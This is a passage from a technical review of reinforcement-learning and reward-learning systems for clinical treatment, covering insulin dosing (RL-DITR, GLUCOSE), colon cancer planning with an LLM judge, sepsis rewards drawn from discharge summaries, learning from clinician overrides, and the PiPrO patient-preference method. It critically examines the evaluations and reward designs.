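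The developers then connected RL-DITR to Zhongshan Hospital's computer system, where endocrinologists reviewed 40 of its recommendations for 20 current patients. They considered about 70% acceptable at first. In a repeat review, after working with the system for at least two weeks, they would adopt 77.5%. The developers interpret the rise as growing trust. If the doctors reviewed the same recommendations both times, as is usual in a test–retest design, the rise reflects a change in their opinion rather than better recommendations.

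### Sixteen patients and no comparison group

In 2022, RL-DITR recommended insulin doses for 16 inpatients for up to five days. Doctors chose the initial regimen, and the software adjusted it. A doctor reviewed the recommended doses twice a day and adopted 90.2% of them. According to the developers' code page, *RL-DITR*, the user specifies the type and timing of insulin, and the program returns only the doses.

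| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose | 11.1 mmol/L (200 mg/dL) | 8.6 mmol/L (155 mg/dL) |
| Time in range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 10.6% | 0.9% |

Glucose control improved substantially without more time in hypoglycaemia, which is a good result for a feasibility study. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, but with only 16 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 17%.

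As in the iNCDSS pilot study, hospital care alone could have lowered the patients' glucose, so the trial does not show how much of the improvement came from the software. The developers' sample-size calculation appears to assume that mean glucose would start at 11 mmol/L and fall by 2.5 mmol/L when clinicians adjusted the insulin without the software. With RL-DITR, it fell by the same amount.

A randomised comparison with specialists would show whether RL-DITR can match or beat them. Researchers would also need a third group, treated by a policy trained only by imitation, such as iNCDSS, to find out whether the reward improves treatment. If RL-DITR did no better than that policy, the simulated patient and the reward would have added complexity and risk for no benefit.

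### GLUCOSE after heart surgery

*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents GLUCOSE, a system that recommends hourly insulin doses in intensive care during the first day after surgery. The researchers used 5,228 MIMIC-IV patients for training and 920 for testing, plus 649 patients from other American hospitals.

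GLUCOSE learns the long-run value of doses directly from the records, without a simulated patient. It uses conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of doses that doctors rarely gave in similar situations. If doctors gave some patients two units and similar patients six, the data support both doses and the policy can choose between them based on the reward, whereas a cloning term would pull it towards the more common dose. GLUCOSE never recommends more than 10 units an hour.

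GLUCOSE's reward is highest, at 0.2, between 140 and 180 mg/dL, the range recommended for critically ill patients. It falls gradually to −1 at 70 and 220, and stays at −1 beyond those levels. If a patient's glucose went from 160 to 112, which is RL-DITR's ideal, RL-DITR's score would rise by 0.56, while GLUCOSE's would fall by 0.48, to −0.28. Different patients may justify different targets, but neither reward would be safe to transfer to the other setting without review. GLUCOSE also has a shorter effective horizon, about three hours with its discount factor of 0.67, compared with more than a day for RL-DITR.

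GLUCOSE's recommendations reflect the targets. They differed most from doctors' doses at a glucose of about 140, where doctors gave an average of 5.9 units and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. Its reward starts to fall below 140, so a larger dose would do little to increase the reward.

GLUCOSE also estimates the whole distribution of possible future rewards instead of only the average. Desman and colleagues argue that this helps with rare but critical events such as hypoglycaemia. The distribution can show that a dose carries a small chance of hypoglycaemia, but it cannot distinguish a glucose of 69 mg/dL from one of 30 mg/dL, because both score −1 here too.

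The researchers trained 200 versions and kept the one with the best lower confidence limit on the internal test patients. Its estimated score on those patients was 0.0, compared with −1.29 for the doctors. The difference was smaller in the other hospitals, where it scored −0.63 and the doctors scored −1.02. The internal estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same patients to choose the version. Both estimates come from fitted Q-evaluation, which Frost and colleagues found far too optimistic when they divided records into two- or four-hour blocks. They did not test the one-hour blocks that GLUCOSE uses.

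For the human validation, two endocrinologists chose hourly doses for 20 past patients. Unlike GLUCOSE, they could see each patient's entire record, including the doses actually given and the glucose levels that followed. Six other clinicians then did the same.

| Source of the dose | Average difference from endocrinologists: MIMIC-IV (units) | Average difference from endocrinologists: other hospitals (units) |
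|---|---|---|
| Treating clinicians | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| GLUCOSE | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Senior intensivists | 0.82 | 1.58 |
| Junior intensivists | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| Nurse practitioners | 1.23 | 2.28 |

GLUCOSE's doses were significantly closer to the endocrinologists' recommendations than the treating clinicians' doses were. This agreement is more informative than agreement with ordinary prescriptions, because an endocrinologist who sees that a dose was followed by hypoglycaemia can recommend a lower one. But the endocrinologists may also have been aiming for the 140 to 180 range, so part of the agreement may reflect a shared target. GLUCOSE did not differ significantly from the three groups that also had hindsight.

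In the last phase, two more senior intensivists rated all the plans without knowing their source. They scored GLUCOSE as similar to or better than the clinicians for safety, effectiveness and acceptability. Like RL-DITR's panels, they rated plans rather than results, and in this case no patient has received the recommended doses. The hourly format is also a problem, because GLUCOSE recommends each new dose based on the glucose level that the doctor's earlier insulin produced. If GLUCOSE had given less insulin at two o'clock, the patient's glucose at three would have been different.

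## Rewards learned from clinical notes, treatment plans and overrides

A recorded insulin dose does not show why a doctor chose it, but doctors often give their reasons in clinical notes and sometimes mention the alternatives they considered. In 2026, several research groups used language models to extract this information from patient records and build rewards from it. Another group proposed learning from cases where clinicians reject a program's advice.

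### Training a language model on oncologists' plans

In *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026), Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues trained a language model to choose the first drug treatment for colon cancer. They used the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco, and kept 142 of them for testing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 extracted each patient's treatment plan and the reasons for it from the oncologists' notes. It also turned the notes into a structured patient record, with instructions to leave out the plan.

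The model being trained was a small version of Meta's Llama. It started with a one-line summary of the patient and had five turns to request facts, such as the tumour's stage or a gene mutation, and recommend a treatment. For each question, a search program returned the closest matching field in the record. The program never indicated that a fact was missing, so a question about an unrecorded test returned some other fact.

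GPT-5.2 then acts as judge. It compares the whole attempt with the oncologist's plan and reasons, which Llama never sees, and gives three scores from 0 to 5:

- **Information:** did the model ask for the facts it needed, and stop once it had them?
- **Regimen:** how closely do the recommended drugs match the oncologist's?
- **Reasoning:** did the model connect the facts to its recommendation correctly?

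The reward is

(information + regimen + reasoning) / 15 − 0.2 if any request was invalid − 0.4 if there was no recommendation.

For each training patient, Llama makes eight attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The researchers tried two ways of comparing attempts. GRPO compares their total rewards, so an attempt with good questions and the wrong drugs can get the same total as one with poor questions and the right drugs. GDPO compares the attempts on each score separately, then combines the results.

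| Source of the plan | Test patients | Reward | Information | Regimen | Reasoning | Attempts with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 142 | 0.34 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 1.93 | 86% |
| Llama with GRPO | 142 | 0.57 | 2.75 | 3.37 | 2.69 | 96% |
| Llama with GDPO | 142 | 0.61 | 2.95 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 142 | 0.51 | 2.98 | 2.70 | 3.02 | 83% |
| Four oncologists | 34 | 0.57 | 3.00 | 2.91 | 2.68 | 100% |
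| Llama with GDPO | 34 | 0.60 | 2.93 | 3.38 | 2.80 | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34 | 0.54 | 2.97 | 2.95 | 3.00 | 87% |

Training clearly improved Llama, and two other small models also improved, although the researchers ran each training configuration only once. The trained Llama's lead over GPT-5.2 is less impressive. GPT-5.2 asked an average of 38 questions per case and made no recommendation in 17% of its attempts. The 0.4 penalty for making no recommendation accounts for about two thirds of the gap in reward. The judge's instructions also set the regimen score for these attempts to zero. If the judge followed those instructions, the average regimen score among attempts that ended in a recommendation was about 3.5 for the trained Llama and 3.3 for GPT-5.2.

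Training raised the number of questions per case from 9.0 to 11.2 in the better GDPO version but lowered it in the GRPO version. The statement in the paper's abstract that the number fell during training is therefore true only of the GRPO version.

### When several treatments are defensible

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an oncologist's plan may be one of several reasonable choices. They excluded patients whose notes contained no definite plan. The judge gives partial credit for equivalent treatments, and two thirds of the positive reward is for reasoning and gathering information. They did not grade the model mainly on published guidelines, because oncologists often depart from these to suit a particular patient.

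Other cancer projects rely more on guidelines. *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026) describes a model that was trained and tested on 395 cases annotated by oncologists and that retrieves current guidelines as it plans. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), a study of liver cancer, uses a reward that combines guideline-based treatment ranking with survival prediction. But a model that predicts survival accurately can still fail to identify which treatment would prolong it.

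The partial credit in the colon cancer study may have less effect than intended. The judge's instructions give FOLFOX and CAPOX as an example of equivalent regimens. Both contain oxaliplatin, but CAPOX uses tablets in place of FOLFOX's infusion of about two days. If the oncologist prescribed FOLFOX, a model that recommends CAPOX can score at most 4, because only an exact match scores 5.

GDPO can turn that one-point difference into a strong preference. It converts each score into

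(score − average of the eight scores) / standard deviation of the eight scores.

If four attempts recommend FOLFOX and score 5, and four recommend CAPOX and score 4, the average is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the converted scores are +1 and −1. If the second four had recommended a dangerous drug and scored 0, the converted scores would also be +1 and −1. Training would therefore discourage CAPOX as strongly as the dangerous drug. CAPOX gets a higher converted score when some of the eight attempts are worse, but as the model improves, more groups will contain only good treatments.

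### Good care or a good match

The oncologists' scores suggest that the reward partly measures resemblance to the notes. Four oncologists worked through 34 of the test cases using the same question-and-answer system and averaged 2.91 for regimen. A score of 3 means the main regimen was right, or equivalent to the right one, but had a flaw such as a missing component. Either these specialists often chose poor treatments, or reasonable treatments lost points under the rubric. The limited record and the search program's irrelevant answers may also have hindered the oncologists. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as suggestive because it is small.

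A better test would have several oncologists plan the same cases and score each plan against the others. If the plans typically scored 2.9 against one another, a model that scored 3.4 against the notes would probably have learned the hospital's habits. This study gave each case to only one oncologist. Three of the hospital's oncologists wrote the original plans for 103 of the 142 test patients, so a model could do well by learning their preferences.

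The other two scores do not solve this problem, because the judge also compares the model's questions and reasoning with the notes. A model that found a better treatment than the oncologist's would lose points, just as RL-DITR would have for a better insulin dose than the expert panel's. The reward does not depend on whether the patient lived longer or had serious side effects. The judge also ignores doses, so a full dose and a reduced dose of the same drugs would get the same regimen score, although the full dose could be dangerous for a frail patient.

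GPT-5.2 extracted the plans, built the patient records and judged the results. If it misread a note, it would later grade the trained model against that error. Training also rewards any plan that GPT-5.2 scores highly, whether or not the plan is good. Independent oncologists could check for this by grading a sample of plans without seeing the original notes.

### Ranking patients' recoveries from discharge summaries

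Notes can also describe how treatment turned out. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used the discharge summaries of 25,370 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV. Earlier sepsis rewards relied on survival or a few measurements, and the researchers wanted a reward that also distinguished a quick recovery from months of disability.

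A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and gave the stay a score:

| Score | Course of the illness |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sudden or early death that treatment might have prevented |
| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible decline |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting harm, or a move to end-of-life care |
| 4 | Partial recovery |
| 5 | Good recovery |

The model also rated from 0 to 1 how much the summary revealed about sepsis treatment. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries. The model's score exactly matched a clinician's 72% of the time, about as often as two clinicians' scores matched each other (74%). The model therefore rates summaries much as clinicians do, though the same summary could mislead both.

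The researchers then paired stays with different scores. A neural network gives a reward r(s, a) to every four-hour block, and R is the total for a stay. For a better stay i and a worse stay j, the training loss is

w × log(1 + exp(m − (Rᵢ − Rⱼ))).

This is Smart Imitator's loss with a margin m and a weight w added. The margin grows with the difference in scores, so the network has to separate a 5 from a 1 more widely than a 5 from a 4. The weight is the difference in scores multiplied by both summaries' relevance ratings. A pair with scores of 5 and 2 and ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16. If the second summary barely mentioned sepsis treatment and had a rating of 0.2, the weight would be 0.54.

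Unlike Smart Imitator, this method compares different patients, so its reward can also capture which patient states are good. But the ranking also reflects how ill the patients were to begin with. For example, the scoring instructions include metastatic cancer and frailty as signs of an expected death, and no choice of fluids in intensive care could have changed either.

### What changed in the policy

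Tan and colleagues trained policies with the same algorithm but different rewards. The policy trained with the reward from discharge summaries recommended minimal treatment for most patients with milder organ failure. For more severe cases, it moved towards moderate fluids and selective use of vasopressors. The doctors had mostly given low doses to both groups.

To evaluate each policy, the researchers measured how far the doctors' doses were from its recommendations and related this distance to the patients' outcomes. They adjusted for age, other illnesses and several measures of initial severity. The table shows the change in outcomes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in distance.

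| Reward used to train the policy | Odds of death in hospital | Days alive without organ support, out of 7 | Hours until shock resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | × 1.62 | −0.84 | +7.8 |
| Survival | × 1.65 | −0.62 | +5.1 |
| SOFA, lactate and survival | × 1.65 | −0.64 | +5.4 |
| Early warning score and survival | × 1.36 | −0.49 | +6.5 |
| None (random treatment) | × 0.99 | +0.21 | −4.2 |

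Agreement with the new policy was about as strongly associated with survival as agreement with the older policies was, and more strongly associated with a quick recovery. The pattern was similar among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, though the associations were generally weaker. The researchers interpret the results as evidence of clinical alignment, not as proof that the policy causes better recoveries.

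As in the evaluation of RL-DITR, agreement with a policy may only reflect how ill the patients were. Even distance from random treatment was associated with faster recovery. Adjusting for initial severity does not remove this problem, because a patient who deteriorates on the second day gets more drugs and recovers late, and their treatment then differs more from a policy that recommends little treatment. This could also explain why agreement with the new policy was associated with lower doses.

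### Notes written to justify a decision

Doctors write discharge summaries after they know the outcome, and may want to show that their care was appropriate. Suppose two patients with identical records both die of septic shock after a delay in starting vasopressors. One doctor writes that the patient collapsed before treatment could take effect. The other writes that shock persisted despite appropriate care, which the scoring instructions list as a sign of a score of 2. The first death might score 1, so the reward model would learn to rank one of two identical courses of treatment above the other.

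This bias is limited because a doctor cannot describe a dead patient as having recovered, and the largest differences in score, which carry the most weight, usually separate survivors from patients who died. Wording matters more for distinctions among survivors or among patients who died, which are what the summaries add to a simple survival reward. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that documentation practices can bias the reward and suggest using notes from throughout the stay, which would at least include some written before the outcome was known.

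In the colon cancer study, the reasoning score could be affected by reasons that oncologists record only to justify their choices. An oncologist who gives nearly everyone FOLFOX out of habit will still record a medically acceptable reason, such as the tumour's stage and the patient's general fitness. A model that reproduces this reason scores well, even though that reason did not determine the choice. The patient record comes from the same notes, so it may also omit findings that favoured another drug but seemed unimportant to the oncologist. Researchers could look for such omissions by comparing the notes with the original laboratory and pathology reports.

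### Why clinicians override advice

When a clinician rejects a program's recommendation and chooses another treatment, the record contains a direct comparison between the two. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose using these overrides to train medical AI. They cite a review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts. Hospitals usually treat such figures as a sign of bad alerts or tired staff.

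The authors work for the company Altitude and developed the idea while running a system for managing chronic disease. Their main example is a recommendation to start an SGLT2 inhibitor for heart failure. They distinguish five reasons for overriding it:

| Reason | Example | What the program should update |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | The patient has said that she is not taking her tablets | Its description of the patient |
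| Judgement | An experienced doctor thinks the patient's potassium is too high | The reward |
| Workload | There is no time to explain the drug at this visit | Nothing |
| Local rules | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Its description of the clinic |
| Lack of skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug, so refers the patient | Its estimate of the clinician's skill |

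In each case, the record might show only that the clinician did not prescribe the drug. The program would have to guess the reason from the clinician's past decisions, colleagues' decisions and any reason the clinician selected on screen. Habit is especially hard to identify because it can look like considered judgement. For example, a skilled doctor may refer every patient with heart failure because that is what the department does.

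A program that treated all overrides as judgements could stop recommending a good but difficult treatment, which Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. Their remedy is to estimate each clinician's skill κ, from 0 to 1, and set

P(clinician prefers a′ to the recommendation r) = σ(β × [R(a′) − R(r)]), with β = β₀ + β₁κ,

where σ is the function in Smart Imitator's loss. Training also weights each response by β, so skill counts twice. Imagine that 35 clinicians with κ = 0.2 refer patients to a cardiologist and 15 with κ = 0.9 start the drug. With β₀ = β₁ = 1, the two groups' total influence is 35 × 1.2² = 50 and 15 × 1.9² = 54, so the reward narrowly favours starting the drug. With β₁ = 0.5, the totals are 42 and 32, and it favours referral. The correction therefore works only if β₁ is large enough.

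It also depends on an accurate estimate of skill. The proposed program rates clinicians as more skilled when its current reward predicts their decisions well. A specialist who rejects a mistaken recommendation could therefore appear unskilled, and her overrides would count for less. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the reward against patients' outcomes. But those outcomes are subject to confounding by indication, and if the program stops recommending a treatment, clinicians lose the chance to show that it was right.

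The reward in this proposal also depends on how insurers pay the clinic. According to the proposal, payment for good outcomes encourages better decisions than payment per visit. But a program that learns a mixture of medical and financial value could recommend a treatment because it suits the clinic's contract with the insurer.

None of this has published test results. Singh and colleagues say that validation is under way, and their figures for suppression bias are illustrative.

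In *Modelling Information Perceiving within Clinical Decision Support using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ireddy and Kovalchuk (2024) analysed 541 real assessments in which doctors saw a program's prediction of a patient's risk of type 2 diabetes and rated how understandable it was, whether they agreed with it and how useful it was. They treated the three ratings as steps in a sequence, and coded a rating above a chosen threshold as "continue" and a lower one as "terminate".

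The researchers assumed in turn that each of the eight possible combinations of "continue" and "terminate" was optimal, and found a reward function to match. They did not work out which policy best described the doctors. With three thresholds and four groupings of the data, this produced 96 reward functions. The inferred goal depended on the assumption: with the strictest threshold, stopping had a reward of 10 if doctors were assumed to always stop, and a penalty of 10 if they were assumed to always continue. The study shows that researchers can run IRL on doctors' ratings, but its data did not include overrides or treatment decisions.

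### Where patients' preferences enter

A clinician may also override advice because the patient does not want the treatment. In Singh and colleagues' scheme, this would probably count as private information, so the program would learn about the patient's wishes only if the clinician reported them. Chen and colleagues list patient preferences among the things oncologists consider, but their patient record has no field for preferences, so Llama could not account for a patient's wish to avoid an infusion pump, which might be the best reason to choose CAPOX over FOLFOX.

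The sepsis reward can count against a patient's wishes. A choice of hospice or comfort care strongly favours a score of 3, below any recovery that scores 4 or 5. A patient who did not want prolonged life support may have been aiming for a peaceful death, and the program cannot represent that aim.

Patients and clinicians can disagree about which features of a drug matter most, even for routine drugs. In *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) cite a study of six features of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Patients cared most about avoiding liver damage, followed by how they would take the drug and how often. Clinicians ranked how the drug is taken and how often last.

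PiPrO is a method for combining the two views. A language model represents each case once from the community's perspective and once from a physician's. A small neural network scores both versions, and the program combines them as

α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score.

The method learns α from how well its predictions agree with feedback from each group. Templin and colleagues tested it on 10,000 simulated cases, with an outcome such as whether a patient takes a medicine as prescribed. When they made community feedback less reliable, α moved towards the physicians, and when they made physicians more biased, it moved towards the community. Both times it tended to approach 0 or 1. But predictions of the true outcome were most accurate when α was between about 0.4 and 0.6, so learning to agree with the feedback made them less accurate.

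No patients or doctors took part, and the simulation leaves out the kind of disagreement in the cholesterol example. Each simulated case has one correct answer, so whenever the groups disagree, at least one is wrong. A patient who prefers a weekly injection to a daily tablet is not making an error. PiPrO also uses a single α for everyone, so it cannot give more weight to the patient's view when the choice is mainly about convenience.

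Templin and colleagues describe two other approaches that give individual patients more influence. One uses surveys to estimate how each patient weighs quality of life against survival, and looks for the treatment that best fits those priorities. The other recommends a set of treatments with nearly equal expected results and lets the patient and doctor choose. For colon cancer, such a program could offer both FOLFOX and CAPOX. The doctor could ask which one the patient prefers, so the program would not need to infer that preference from the record.
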